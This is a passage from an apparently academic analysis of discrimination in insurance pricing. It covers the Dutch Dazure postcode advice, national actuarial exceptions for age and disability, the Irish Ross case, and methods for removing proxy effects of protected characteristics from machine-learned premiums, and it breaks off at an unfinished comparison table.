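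However, the life expectancies cover smokers and non-smokers together and include people in poor health. Dazure already charged smokers and people in poor health more, so if these groups were more common in the lower income classes, its premiums already reflected part of the mortality gap. The figures are also based on people's own income, which predicts mortality better than the average income in their area.

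A convincing comparison would use death rates between the ages of 40 and 65 for non-smokers in similar health, separately for each class of postcode area. The surcharge would match the risk if these rates were 50 percent higher in the poorest areas than in the richest, but much of it would have no basis in risk if they were only 20 percent higher.

The College gave several other reasons for finding the disadvantage proportionate:

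- Dazure charged people in poorer areas more but did not refuse to insure them.
- Five large income classes still spread the risk widely, whereas Vellekoop thought that 20 classes might undermine solidarity between customers.
- Dazure offered small amounts of cover, which suited people with low incomes.
- An area's average income softened the differences between rich and poor households.

The last reason can also count against postcode pricing. Suppose two households each earn €3,500 a month, but one lives in a lower-middle area and the other in one of the richest. The first pays €17.67 and the second €13.58. If well-paid people of non-Western origin live in poorer areas more often than other well-paid people, postcode pricing puts them at a disadvantage that pricing based on their own income would not.

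### The alternatives it rejected

The College asked whether another factor could replace the postcode and have a smaller effect on people of non-Western origin. It considered each of the experts' suggestions and the customer's own income.

| Alternative | Why the College rejected it |
|---|---|
| Own income | People of non-Western origin have lower incomes on average, and the insurer would have to check each customer's proof of income |
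| Education | 24 percent of people of non-Western origin had a higher education, against 32 percent of people of Dutch origin, and it takes more work to check |
| Employment | People of Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese and Antillean origin are less often in work, and checking it also takes more effort |
| Smoking and weight | Dazure already used them |
| Diet, drinking, exercise and stress | They would only refine the estimate and take more work to record |
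| Blood pressure, hereditary conditions and chronic illness | Insurers may not require a medical test for less than €250,000 of cover, and questionnaire answers are harder to turn into a prediction than a postcode |
| Wealth | It is closely linked to income, and households of non-Western origin had very little |

The College was right to reject weight and smoking as alternatives, since a factor already in the premium cannot replace another one. Its reasoning on the other alternatives is weaker. It showed that several of them would also put people of non-Western origin at a disadvantage, but did not calculate whether the disadvantage would be smaller. The example of the two households suggests that using a person's own income could make it smaller.

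Education deserved closer attention. Both experts considered it a better predictor than income because it probably affects how long people live, though some newer studies questioned this. In the College's figures, people of non-Western origin were a quarter less likely to have a higher education, but less than half as likely to live in the richest areas. The missing 21 percent makes this comparison uncertain, but pricing by education might well have had a smaller effect on this group.

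Checking education also seems less difficult than Dazure claimed. *Vragen van het lid Nijboer (PvdA) aan de Minister van Financiën* (Nijboer and Kaag, 2022) discusses Promovendum, which sells non-life insurance mainly to people with a higher education and looks at each customer's highest completed qualification. Customers with an advanced vocational diploma can also buy its policies, at a slightly higher premium. Kaag, then finance minister, replied that the law allowed this as long as it did not lead to prohibited indirect discrimination on a protected ground.

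The College also looked only for a factor to replace the postcode. It did not consider reducing the postcode's effect on premiums, for example by halving the differences, or letting customers in poor areas prove that they had a higher income. With the second option, everyone else could still have bought the policy quickly online.

It also did not examine what would happen if Dazure dropped the factor. If its customers were spread across the five classes in the same proportions as people of Dutch or other Western origin, a common premium of €15.21 a month would bring in the same amount. Customers in the richest areas would pay €1.63 more a month, and those in the poorest €4.19 less. Finvita might then no longer have been the cheapest policy in Tuindorp. That is a real commercial loss, but whether it would have made the policy unviable depends on how many customers would have left.

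### Refusing customers: mortgages and caravans

In 2006 the Commissie Gelijke Behandeling, the predecessor of the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, had reached the opposite conclusion about mortgage lenders that turned down applicants living in certain postcode areas, whatever their own financial situation. It found indirect discrimination by origin. In the Dazure advice, the College distinguished the two cases because Dazure, unlike the lenders, did not exclude people, and because insurance is about spreading risk.

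The lenders also had better information. A lender can check an applicant's income and debts, which predict the ability to repay a loan much better than the address does. An insurer cannot find out when a healthy 40-year-old will die, so it has to rely more on group averages. This supports the College's distinction, though a high enough price has the same effect as a refusal.

The body has been less consistent about insurers that refuse to cover caravans used as homes. The Dazure advice relied on the 2006 opinion, which had accepted such a refusal to keep the product simple, but the College decided differently four years after the advice. In a review of its 2018 cases, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens describes an insurer, one of the last to offer such cover, that ended home and contents insurance for the caravans of 232 customers. The College held that this was prohibited discrimination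 based on race, which in Dutch equality law includes ethnic origin.

The 2018 opinion unsettled the industry. In its guidance, *Verzekeraars maken onderscheid*, the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars) still cited the 2006 opinion as support for selling only to chosen groups, but warned that the College had just issued a new opinion on this point, which raised many questions.

The two caravan opinions are hard to reconcile, but the later one fits the Dazure advice in one respect. A customer in Overvecht could choose from 15 cheaper policies, while the caravan owners had almost no alternatives. But the change between the two opinions weakens the College's argument about target groups. An insurer may design a product for a particular market, but it can no longer assume that this justifies the effect on an ethnic group.

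### Would the policy survive a strict test?

The Dazure advice does not bind courts, and the way it came about limits its weight. Organisations can ask the College to review their own policies, as Dazure, the product's developer, did here. Dazure supplied the premiums and some of the research, and could question both experts at a hearing. The College lists no customers or organisations representing people of non-Western origin among those it heard. In a contested case, an opponent might have noticed the error in the percentage or asked for death rates.

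The College's treatment of alternatives would probably not meet the strict standard that *CHEZ* set a year later. The College concluded that no alternative was both less discriminatory and "equally practical". Few alternatives pass this test, because asking almost any question takes more effort than looking up a postcode. Under a strict reading, the insurer would have to show that the extra effort was unreasonable, for example because checking education would cost more than a small policy earns.

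In *CHEZ*, other electricity companies managed without high meters, which was evidence that CHEZ could too. The College might have found similar evidence among the 15 providers with cheaper policies in Overvecht, but it did not look into how they set their premiums. If several of them did not use postcodes, Dazure would have struggled to show that it needed to.

The College's later guidance, *Discriminatie door risicoprofielen* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2021), is stricter about convenience, but it is a framework for a different kind of decision, in which public authorities use risk profiles to select people for checks. It cites the Dazure case as an example of how postcodes can lead to indirect discrimination. It also warns that people often confuse correlation with causation, and that data from past checks can reflect prejudice.

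Under the 2021 framework, the criteria in a profile must together be relevant and objective enough to help achieve the aim, and the authority must always be able to explain its selection. Courts also consider whether the profile includes other relevant characteristics and whether there are reasonable alternatives. Dazure would do fairly well on including other characteristics, because it combined the postcode with age, smoking and health. But under the framework a limited interest cannot justify a serious restriction of equal treatment, and saving a few questions on a website is a limited interest.

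The framework's strictest rules would not apply to Dazure, because they cover authorities that use origin or nationality itself as a criterion. Those rules require very weighty reasons and do not accept mere practicality as a justification. Death records are also less open to prejudice than fraud statistics, because checking a group more often uncovers more fraud but does not increase the number of deaths. But the College wrote that the test is generally stricter when a profile decides whether someone receives a right than when it only selects them for a check. A postcode that sets a premium likewise affects the customer directly.

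The College has since become more cautious about risk profiles. In its *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2025), which replaced the 2021 framework, it urges public bodies and companies to use them with extreme restraint. The new framework expressly covers insurers that look for false claims, and cites two 2024 opinions in which the College found that banks had discriminated on the ground of race when screening transactions. The framework deals with enforcement, not premiums, so it does not overrule the Dazure advice.

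Insurers may also read more into that advice than it supports. The Verbond van Verzekeraars tells them in its checklist that the College considers a distinction legitimate if it serves the company's interests and is not directly discriminatory. That test is too lenient after *WABE*, which requires a genuine need. Other items on the checklist are stricter than the advice. The association recommends basing factors on causal links where possible and asks how closely the premium fits the individual customer. In the College's opinion on medical surcharges, individual evidence had helped the insurer, which had consulted the customer's specialist.

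Dazure's policy would probably not survive a strict test on the evidence it gave the College. The main gap is data on deaths during the term, which an insurer could get from its own claims records or official statistics. If those data showed that mortality still differed between areas after accounting for smoking and health, a court could well accept some postcode pricing. It would be harder to justify the full 43 percent difference without first trying a smaller one, or to justify denying customers the chance to show that the average for their street does not fit them.

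## Age and disability: national exceptions for actuarial evidence

Dazure used postcodes to estimate income, but it used age openly and asked customers about their health. No insurer in the EU may use ethnic origin that way. EU law leaves the rules on age and disability to the member states when consumers buy insurance for themselves, and several national laws let insurers use these traits if they have evidence that the risk differs. The laws differ in what evidence they accept and in whether good statistics are enough to justify the use.

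### Why age and health differ from ethnic origin

The main argument for allowing insurers to price by age is Kokott's point that everyone passes through different ages. Suppose a motor insurer charges a base premium of €400 a year, multiplied by 1.6 up to age 25, 1.0 from 26 to 70, and 1.4 after that. Everyone who drives the same car from age 18 to 80 pays €28,720 in total. If the insurer added 15 percent for drivers of one ethnic origin, each of them would pay €4,308 more over those years.

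This argument is weaker for people who buy insurance only at an age when premiums are high, such as a widow who starts driving again at 72. A fair lifetime total also does little to help a 77-year-old who cannot find an insurer this year.

Price differences based on disability do not even out over a lifetime. Someone born with a heart defect may pay more for life insurance at every age. The argument for letting insurers consider health is that an illness can itself cause the loss they cover, whereas ethnic origin is at most correlated with such causes. That is a good reason for a life insurer to ask about heart disease, but not for charging all disabled people more, since some disabilities, such as deafness, need not shorten life.

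Article 25 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU has joined, prohibits discrimination against disabled people in health and life insurance and requires insurers to provide both in a "fair and reasonable manner". This wording leaves room for risk-based prices but does not specify how much evidence an insurer needs to justify them.

### Comparing the national tests

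| Rule | Characteristics | Evidence the insurer needs | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: General Equal Treatment Act, section 20(2) | Religion, disability, age and sexual identity | A calculation based on recognised actuarial principles, especially one that uses statistics | None stated |
| Ireland: Equal Status Acts, section 5(2)(d) | No list, but EU law rules out ethnic origin, and sex in new contracts | Actuarial or statistical data from a reliable source, or other underwriting or commercial factors | The treatment must be reasonable |
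| UK: Equality Act 2010, Schedule 3, on age | Age | Relevant information from a reliable source, if the insurer uses age to assess risk | None stated |
| UK: Equality Act 2010, Schedule 3, on disability | Disability | Relevant information from a reliable source | It must be reasonable to act on the information |
| Netherlands: disability act | Disability and chronic illness | An objective justification, available only for indirect discrimination | The means must be appropriate and necessary |

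The German wording, reproduced in a Universität Trier collection of statutes, permits a difference in treatment only if it rests on "recognised principles of risk-adequate calculation". A 2024 research paper for the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, explains this term as a summary of the principles that actuaries follow. The insurers' association, GDV, accepts in its *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* that the insurer must prove it meets this test if a customer sues, and that a court may review the calculation in full. This is good evidence that the burden is real, because GDV represents the companies that carry it.

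The Irish exception is worded more broadly, because it allows an insurer without adequate statistics to rely on other commercial factors. But the treatment must be reasonable whether the insurer relies on statistics or on those other factors.

The UK exceptions remained in force after the UK left the EU. The Equality Act implemented the EU directives on sex and ethnic origin, but EU law never required the Act's rules on age and disability in services. The exception for age covers anything done in connection with a financial service, and a provider needs reliable information only when it uses age to assess risk. The exception for disability is narrower, because it must also be reasonable to act on the information.

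These differences matter for the parts of a price that are unrelated to claims. Suppose an insurer charges a 23-year-old 60 percent more because of expected claims, and another 5 percent because young customers rarely compare prices. In Germany, the exception can cover only the 60 percent, because the 5 percent is not part of a risk calculation. In the UK, the exception for age may cover both, and the insurer might not need any data for the 5 percent. In Ireland, the insurer could cite young customers' habits as a commercial factor, but would have to persuade a tribunal that the surcharge was reasonable.

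The Dutch disability act has no separate actuarial exception. Finance minister Hoekstra explained in an answer published in the records of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2019) that the act has applied to insurers' services since 14 June 2016. An insurer may not decide in advance to refuse everyone with a certain disability or chronic illness, or to charge them all a certain high premium. It may take health risks into account if the resulting disadvantage is indirect and objectively justified.

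Dutch law is less specific about age. In a later answer to the Tweede Kamer, the government wrote that age differences in motor insurance could also be objectively justified, but declined to judge whether insurers had such a justification. A driver who objects to an age surcharge can go to a civil court or the financial complaints body Kifid. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, which can give customers with a chronic illness a free, specialised opinion, has no power to decide age complaints of this kind.

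### *Ross*: a 77-year-old driver and the missing figures

The Equality Tribunal's *Jim Ross V Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Plc* (2003) is the most detailed Irish test of an insurer's age statistics. Jim Ross was 77 and thought his insurer's renewal price exorbitant, so in January 2001 he phoned Royal & Sun Alliance for a quote. The company told him it did not quote for new customers over 70, and did not ask about his seven-year no-claims bonus.

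The company had adopted this policy in 1992, after its pricing manager found that the youngest and oldest drivers tended to have the largest claims. It already insured many older drivers because of a 1985 campaign, and it kept existing customers when they turned 70. Its managers argued that a small insurer could not afford to take on more drivers from a group with such volatile claims.

The statistics did not hold up well at the hearings:

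- The company no longer had the figures from 1985 to 1992 on which it had based the policy.
- Some figures in its reports for 1994 to 1997 did not add up, and the pricing manager could not explain why.
- Its computer records for 1997 and 1998 were incomplete, so the review in October 2000, which it relied on to refuse Ross, used data from 1999 alone.
- When it put the 1999 data into new software in 2003, some of the results were significantly different.

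One year of claims data is a weak basis for any conclusion about a small group. Suppose an insurer covers 500 drivers over 70 and expects 20 injury claims a year from them. By chance alone, the number of claims would be below 16 or above 24 in about one year in three, so the insurer could easily mistake a bad year for a higher risk.

Cyril Connolly, a statistician who gave evidence for Ross, said that the claims of drivers over 70 appeared to be in line with the average for all the company's customers. The company maintained that costs rose with age after 70. Both could be true, because the overall average includes young drivers, who are expensive to insure, so drivers over 70 could match it and still cost more than middle-aged drivers.

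The equality officer, Brian O'Byrne, accepted that the pricing manager had acted professionally, but did not accept that the data came from a source on which it was reasonable to rely. An insurer therefore has to keep its data and be able to repeat the calculation, because showing that a competent expert reviewed the data is not enough to defend a price difference.

The company also cited commercial factors: its older customers, its small market share and its need to balance risks. O'Byrne replied that by refusing everyone over 70, the company had ignored other relevant factors, including a driver's health, experience, claims history and car. The company had also signed an industry agreement not to turn drivers down because of age alone.

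The company also had not shown that taking on older customers would threaten its business. It did not know how many people over 70 it had turned away or how many would come if it changed its policy. A former manager could not recall the industry's committee for declined drivers ever sending the company anyone over 70.

Ross won €2,000, roughly what he paid for three years of insurance. But O'Byrne thought there was a case for charging older drivers proportionately more, because even the flawed data indicated that their accidents cost more than those of middle-aged drivers. This remark helps insurers, but it is not an approval of any particular surcharge. If the data were too unreliable to justify a refusal, they could hardly show whether the right factor was 1.2 or 1.6.

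Older customers have since challenged prices and policy terms as well as refusals. The Equality Tribunal's *A Complainant V Insurance Company* (2008) concerned the cost of travel insurance for a person over 65. The Workplace Relations Commission's *Adjudication Officer Decision* concerns a man's complaint, heard in 2024. He had earlier challenged Allianz because its "open drive" cover excluded him, because of his age, from driving on his wife's policy.

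The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service considered a similar defence in a complaint about AXA's age limit for a motor policy. AXA said it was entitled to set the limit as a commercial decision. It also said that the risk of a claim rises with age, and provided links to two online sources to support this. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable and cannot make a legal finding of discrimination.

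General sources of this kind may be reliable, but they support only part of the insurer's case. Evidence that risk rises with age doesn't show why cover should stop at a particular age, especially if the insurer could charge a higher premium instead.

### What German premiums by age can prove

The German supervisor BaFin has examined age-based prices across motor insurance. According to another research paper for the Bundestag (2024), BaFin concluded that these tariffs rest on recognised principles of calculation and found no sign that they broke section 20(2). It noted that customers aged 63 to 67 paid the lowest average premiums of any age group, despite certain age surcharges. Customers over 82 paid about half as much as 18-year-olds, who have had no time to earn a large no-claims discount. For partial cover, which pays for losses such as theft, the oldest group paid the lowest rate.

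These comparisons suggest that insurers do not treat older drivers badly overall, but they are weak evidence about the age factor. If the base premium is €1,000, decades without a claim might reduce it to €250 for a 65-year-old. An 83-year-old with the same record and an age factor of 1.5 would pay €375, half of the €750 that an 18-year-old pays. The 83-year-old's premium is low because of the claims record, and it would look just as favourable if 1.5 were far too high for the actual risk.

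Comparing the claims of 83-year-olds and 65-year-olds with the same record, car and mileage would test the factor. It would be accurate if the older group cost 50 percent more. BaFin's conclusion may well be right, since it considered more than the average premiums and saw nothing unusual in the tariffs from an actuarial point of view. But an individual insurer would still have to defend its own factor in court.

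A bill that the German government sent to parliament in 2026 would not change this test. In section 20(2), the *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026) would only replace the word for age, "Alter", with "Lebensalter", which makes clear that it means a person's years of life. Parliament scheduled the first reading for 11 June 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Erste Lesung zur Novelle des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes*).

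However, the bill would make insurers' calculations easier to challenge. Customers would have four months instead of two to make a claim, and could use a free conciliation service attached to the federal anti-discrimination commissioner. The conciliator could ask an insurer for further information and documents before making a non-binding settlement proposal.

The GDV objects to giving conciliation to an institution with a mandate to support people who may have suffered discrimination. It prefers existing consumer bodies, such as the insurance ombudswoman, who received 28,904 complaints in 2025. It also wants the legislature to add a matching insurance exception whenever it protects a new characteristic. That goes too far as a general rule, because the exception is sensible only if insurers can learn something about risk from the characteristic that they could not reasonably learn in another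 way.

German insurers also want disability law to allow risk-based pricing. In the Lobbyregister entry *Gesetz zur Änderung des Behindertengleichstellungsgesetzes* (2025), the GDV welcomes that a draft reform of the disability equality act allows this in principle.

### A Dutch surcharge after serious illness

The Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Balanceren tussen solidariteit en differentiatie* summarises a Dutch opinion of about 2017 in which statistics were only part of the evidence. In 2009 a couple had bought a life policy that built up savings to repay their mortgage and paid out if one of them died early. The wife had been treated for a serious illness in 2004, and her doctors had declared her cured. The insurer accepted her but charged a higher premium.

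When the disability act began to apply to insurance in 2016, the couple asked the insurer to drop the surcharge. It agreed, but only from a later date, so the College had to decide whether the surcharge had been lawful in the months in between.

The College classified it as indirect discrimination because the insurer charged more for a higher risk of death, not for the illness itself. A condition that did not raise this risk would not have led to a surcharge. Van Praag and Slooff, who describe what appears to be the same case, add that the insurer did not charge all chronically ill customers more.

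This classification was decisive, because the Dutch act has no actuarial exception like Germany's that could have excused direct discrimination. Yet the treatment was close to direct discrimination, because the insurer knew about the higher risk only from the woman's medical history. By the same reasoning, a surcharge for men would count as a surcharge for accident risk, an argument EU law does not accept for sex.

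The distinction is easier to defend if the insurer assesses each customer's risk. Suppose people with a certain diagnosis have, on average, twice the normal risk of death, so that they cost €20 a month to insure instead of €10. Half of them had early treatment and cost only €12, while the others cost €28. If the insurer charges everyone with the diagnosis €20, the first half pay €8 a month too much, even though medical evidence could tell them apart from the others.

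When the Dutch parliament debated the act, it recognised that statistics may not be enough, because people with the same diagnosis can have very different life expectancies. The insurer in this case had also obtained information from the specialist who treated the woman, which helped persuade the College that the surcharge was appropriate.

The insurer said it aimed to maintain a sound, affordable and viable insurance system and the solidarity on which it depends. The College accepted this as a real need. It also found the surcharge necessary to prevent adverse selection. Other customers still bore part of the woman's extra risk, so the College thought the insurer had balanced solidarity against accurate pricing.

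The individual medical evidence makes this opinion stronger than the Dazure advice, but the argument about customers leaving was again fairly general. If 2 percent of customers are former patients who each cost €5 a month more than the average healthy customer, insuring them without a surcharge raises everyone's premium by €0.10 a month. Few people would change insurer to save that amount, though it could grow if the low price for people with serious illnesses led more of them to apply.

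The act's rules could make a practical difference in funeral insurance. Hoekstra confirmed to parliament that some funeral insurers refused people with heart conditions or cancer, people who had recovered from an illness, and babies who were not healthy at birth. An insurer that refuses people based on a list of diagnoses falls under the ban he described in the same answer. An insurer that assesses an individual's life expectancy has a better defence, although that person may still be refused.

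### A stricter view from Finnish credit scoring

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal was much stricter about group statistics in a March 2018 case, which concerned credit rather than insurance. The lender Svea Ekonomi had refused a man credit for purchases from an online shop on the basis of a points system that used sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence.

The lender awarded points according to how many people in each group had a poor payment record. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man had no record of missed payments, and the lender had not looked into his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

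The tribunal found multiple discrimination. It held that statistics about other people's payment behaviour could not replace an assessment of the applicant's own ability to pay, and it prohibited the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine.

An insurer could point out that Svea Ekonomi, like the Dutch mortgage lenders, could have checked the applicant's finances, while a motor insurer has no equally good guide to a driver's future accidents. The Finnish lender had also openly used sex, which EU law forbids in consumer credit in any event. The decision therefore does not show that Finland would reject a well-supported age factor in motor insurance.

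The comparison is most useful where an insurer ignores individual evidence that it could easily get. Royal & Sun Alliance did not ask Ross about his seven years without a claim, and Svea Ekonomi did not look into the applicant's finances. The Dutch life insurer consulted a specialist and won. The decisions apply different countries' laws, but the use of individual information was important to the result in all of them.

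### The insurance clause in the proposed EU directive

The European Commission's 2008 proposal would have extended equal treatment law on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation to goods and services, replacing these separate national tests with a common minimum. Article 2(7) would have let member states permit proportionate differences in treatment in financial services if age or disability was "a key factor in the assessment of risk" for the product, based on relevant and accurate actuarial or statistical data.

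This would have been stricter than some national laws. Ireland could no longer have accepted purely commercial reasons for using age or disability directly, and the UK, then still a member, could not have allowed an age-based margin without risk data. The clause covered only age and disability, so it would not have supported Germany's exceptions for religion and sexual identity.

The clause closely resembled the old exception for sex, which the Court of Justice annulled in *Test-Achats* because it had no end date. A directive that treated people of all ages as comparable and then allowed different prices indefinitely could have the same flaw. The legislature could make annulment less likely by stating in the directive that people who present different risks because of age or health are not in a comparable situation for insurance. Kokott's argument that age differs from sex would support such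 wording for age, but less so for disability.

The proposal has still not become law. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because there was no prospect of agreement, but it appears to have later decided not to withdraw it. The German bill of June 2026 still refers to EU equality rules on age and disability only in relation to employment.

### When insurers must ignore a past cancer diagnosis

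EU law restricts the use of one kind of health information more directly. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit requires member states to stop insurers from using a past cancer diagnosis for a policy linked to a credit agreement after a set period. Each state chooses the period, up to a maximum of 15 years from the end of treatment. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the necessary laws and were due to apply them from 20 November 2026.

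Suppose a woman's cancer treatment ended in June 2011 and she applies in January 2027 for a loan with insurance that repays it if she dies. The insurer may not use her diagnosis, even if excellent data show that people with her type of cancer still die slightly earlier than others. The time limit makes those data irrelevant, whereas under an actuarial exception the parties could dispute them.

Insurers lose little accuracy under the rule where former patients' risk has fallen close to normal after so many years. For cancers that can return much later, other customers will pay some of the cost.

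The directive does not generally cover loans secured by a mortgage, so it does not by itself protect a former patient who needs life insurance to buy a house. Some national rules go further. France has applied a five-year limit to insurance for many home loans since 2022. The Netherlands introduced a ten-year limit for life and funeral insurance in 2021, after the insurers' association had looked for a common solution.

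A ten-year or fifteen-year limit would not have helped the woman in the Dutch surcharge case when she bought her policy, because her treatment had taken place only about five years earlier. Until the limit is reached, the insurer can still use the diagnosis if national law allows it, and the former patient's protection depends on the quality of the medical and actuarial evidence.

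## How machine-learned prices carry protected characteristics

An insurer that may not price by ethnic origin or sex can delete the characteristic from its data before building a pricing model. The model then cannot use the characteristic directly, but the remaining factors still carry information about it, and a model fitted to past claims will reflect that information. The insurer can measure this effect and remove part of it, but only if it knows its customers' ethnic origin or sex.

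### Three prices for the same customer

In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues compare three ways to price a policy. Let Y be the customer's claims cost, x the factors the insurer may use, such as postcode and car, and d the customer's group under the protected characteristic D. E stands for an expected value, P for a share of customers, and Σ for a sum over all groups.

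- **Full-information price:** μ(x,d) = E[Y | x,d]. This is the expected cost of customers with factors x who belong to group d.
- **Price that ignores D:** μ(x) = Σ μ(x,d) P(d | x). P(d | x) is the share of group d among customers with factors x.
- **"Discrimination-free" price:** h*(x) = Σ μ(x,d) P*(d). P*(d) is a fixed weight for group d, the same for every x.

The second formula shows why deleting D does not remove its influence on prices. A model without D arrives at this formula without anyone programming it, because it learns the average cost in each postcode, and that average depends on which groups live there. The third formula uses the same mix of groups for every postcode instead of the local mix.

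Suppose an insurer has equally many customers in two postcodes, with these expected costs:

| | First postcode | Second postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 80% | 20% |
| Expected cost, group A | €500 | €450 |
| Expected cost, group B | €400 | €350 |
| Price that ignores D | €480 | €370 |
| "Discrimination-free" price with P*(A) = 0.5 | €450 | €400 |

In the first postcode, the price that ignores D is 0.8 × €500 + 0.2 × €400 = €480. With equal weights, the "discrimination-free" price is 0.5 × €500 + 0.5 × €400 = €450.

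Within each group, living in the first postcode adds €50 to the expected cost, but the price that ignores D is €110 higher there. The other €60 comes from the €100 cost difference between the groups, multiplied by the difference of 60 percentage points in group A's share. A member of group B in the first postcode costs €400 but pays €480, largely because most of the neighbours belong to group A. The same effect raised the engine factor from 1.25 to 1.40 in the earlier motor example, and applying the formula would bring it back to 1.25.

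If the insurer ignores D, group A pays €458 on average and group B €392, a gap of €66. The formula changes the averages to €440 and €410, which reduces the gap to €30. A gap remains because more members of group A live in the more expensive postcode.

The name "discrimination-free" is therefore legally misleading. Lindholm and his co-authors use it for a price that does not depend on inferring D from x, and do not claim that it meets any legal definition. Indirect discrimination in EU law requires a particular disadvantage, and group A still has one. But the insurer could defend the remaining €30 much more easily than the original €66, because the €50 postcode difference holds within both groups. To defend the other €36, it would have to argue that people should pay for the average costs of their neighbours' ethnic group.

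Removing the proxy effect can widen the price gap between groups. If the two postcodes swapped populations, so that group A made up 80 percent of customers in the second, the price that ignores D would be €420 in the first postcode and €430 in the second. Group A would pay on average only €6 more than group B. The formula would again set the prices at €450 and €400, and group B would then pay on average €30 more than group A. The law protects both groups, so an insurer that adopts the formula still has to check how it affects each one.

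### What happens in real insurance data

Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, tested several pricing methods on two motor insurance datasets, one with 100,000 liability policies and the other with 17,001 policy records. They treated gender as the protected characteristic. They fitted most of the methods once with a generalised linear model and once with XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting. XGBoost generally predicted claims better but produced larger differences between groups.

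When the models used gender, men paid more on average. When the researchers deleted gender from the larger dataset, women's predicted premiums rose above men's. Boonen and his co-authors attribute this to age, which correlated with gender and served as a proxy for it in the model.

That is probably not the whole explanation, because they report a similar reversal for the "discrimination-free" price, which removes this kind of substitution. The women in the data included more elderly drivers, so higher prices for old age may have raised women's average premium even without a proxy effect.

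Deleting gender also made XGBoost's prices more erratic. Two customers who differed only slightly could get very different premiums, because the model inferred the missing information from combinations of other factors. Such a price would be harder for an insurer to explain to a customer than one based openly on gender.

*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) measures proxy effects on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing a tariff with the nearest tariff that has none. In the postcode example, the nearest such tariff is €450 and €400, each €30 away from the corresponding price that ignores D. The prices that ignore D lie €55 either side of their average, so the measure is 30² ÷ 55², or about 0.30. In a real insurance dataset with ethnicity as the protected characteristic, the paper reports substantial proxy effects for one ethnic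 group and identifies the factors mainly responsible.

A careful risk model does not guarantee a fair final price. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, cite research showing that customers' reactions and price optimisation can undo the fairness an insurer achieves in its cost model. The earlier €70 surcharge on customers who rarely switch cost one group €21 more on average than the other. If that group were group A, adding the surcharge here would widen the gap from €30 to €51.

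Huang and Hooker also examined quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every insurer quoted higher premiums in minority zip codes than in white zip codes with comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year. The data describe areas, not individual customers, and the researchers had to estimate the protected characteristic, so they present the result as an illustration of their method rather than a judgment on any one company.

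### What the formula depends on

The weights P* can affect who pays how much, but in the postcode example they change only the overall price level, because group A costs €100 more in both postcodes. With P*(A) = 0.7, the prices would be €470 and €420, and the insurer would collect €20 too much per customer.

The weights matter more when factors interact, as they often do in machine-learned models. Suppose the expected costs in the second postcode were €420 for group A and €380 for group B. Equal weights would still give prices of €450 and €400 in the two postcodes. But with P*(A) = 0.8, the prices would be €480 and €412, and the gap between the groups' average prices would rise from €30 to about €41. Lindholm et al. suggest using each group's share of the insurer's customers as the weights. That is a sensible default, and an insurer that chooses other weights should have a better reason than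 the resulting prices.

The formula can also give the wrong premium total. The 2022 paper illustrates this with invented health insurance data in which women have more claims than men and 85 percent of smokers are women. An insurer that ignores sex expects 0.229 claims a year from a smoker and 0.176 from a non-smoker. The formula changes these figures to 0.200 and 0.184. Smokers now pay less because their premium no longer reflects the fact that most of them are women, but the premiums cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims.

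The insurer can make up the missing 1.1 percent by adding the same amount to every premium or by raising every premium by the same percentage. It can also adjust the weights. In this example, weighting women at 48.3 percent instead of their actual share of 44.8 percent brings the total back to 112. Solvency is therefore a weak reason for rejecting the method.

Some combinations of rating factors and protected characteristics may not exist. If one of the rating factors is a degree from a girls' college, the insurer has no claims data for men with that degree and cannot calculate their full-information price. It then has to assume a value or drop the factor. This problem gets worse with several protected characteristics. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and a yes-or-no question about disability produce 24 combinations, many of which will be missing in a small postcode. *Discrimination-insensitive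 pricing* (2026) proposes a different method for handling several characteristics at once.

Omitted variables cause a deeper problem. The €50 postcode difference might reflect traffic or another protected characteristic that the insurer did not record. The formula would leave the difference in the price either way. If members of group A cost €100 more only because they drive further, the insurer would do better to ask about mileage than to spread the cost of long-distance driving over everyone.

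Lindholm and his co-authors show that their formula isolates the causal effect of x on claims only under specific assumptions about how x, D and claims are related. Without those assumptions, the formula still breaks the statistical link between x and D, but the insurer cannot say that each customer pays only for what x causes. The formula also does not correct for past injustice. For example, if investigators have rejected more valid claims from one group than from another, the full-information prices already contain that error.

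Above all, the insurer needs to know the protected characteristics of the customers in its past data, though not those of the person asking for a quote. An insurer that deletes this information to avoid discrimination can no longer check whether it succeeded. If the insurer is not allowed to hold the information, or customers refuse to give it, there are partial substitutes. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the formula to data in which random noise hides each customer's true answer. Guessing ethnic origin from other information is riskier, because wrong guesses distort the estimated gap between groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines this problem.

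### Equal average prices and their cost in accuracy

Other methods directly target the price gap between groups. Demographic parity requires that both groups pay the same average price. A stronger version, set out in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023), requires that both groups face the same distribution of prices.

If the insurer in the postcode example can set only one price per postcode, it must charge everyone €425 to equalise the two groups' average prices. If it knows each customer's group, it can instead start from the full-information prices, subtract €65 for group A and add €65 for group B. The barycentre method in the 2023 paper refines this idea by giving each customer the price in a blended distribution that matches their rank within their own group.

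The table compares these options. "Typical error" is the square root of the average squared difference between a customer's price and expected cost.

| Tariff | First postcode | Second postcode | Average gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
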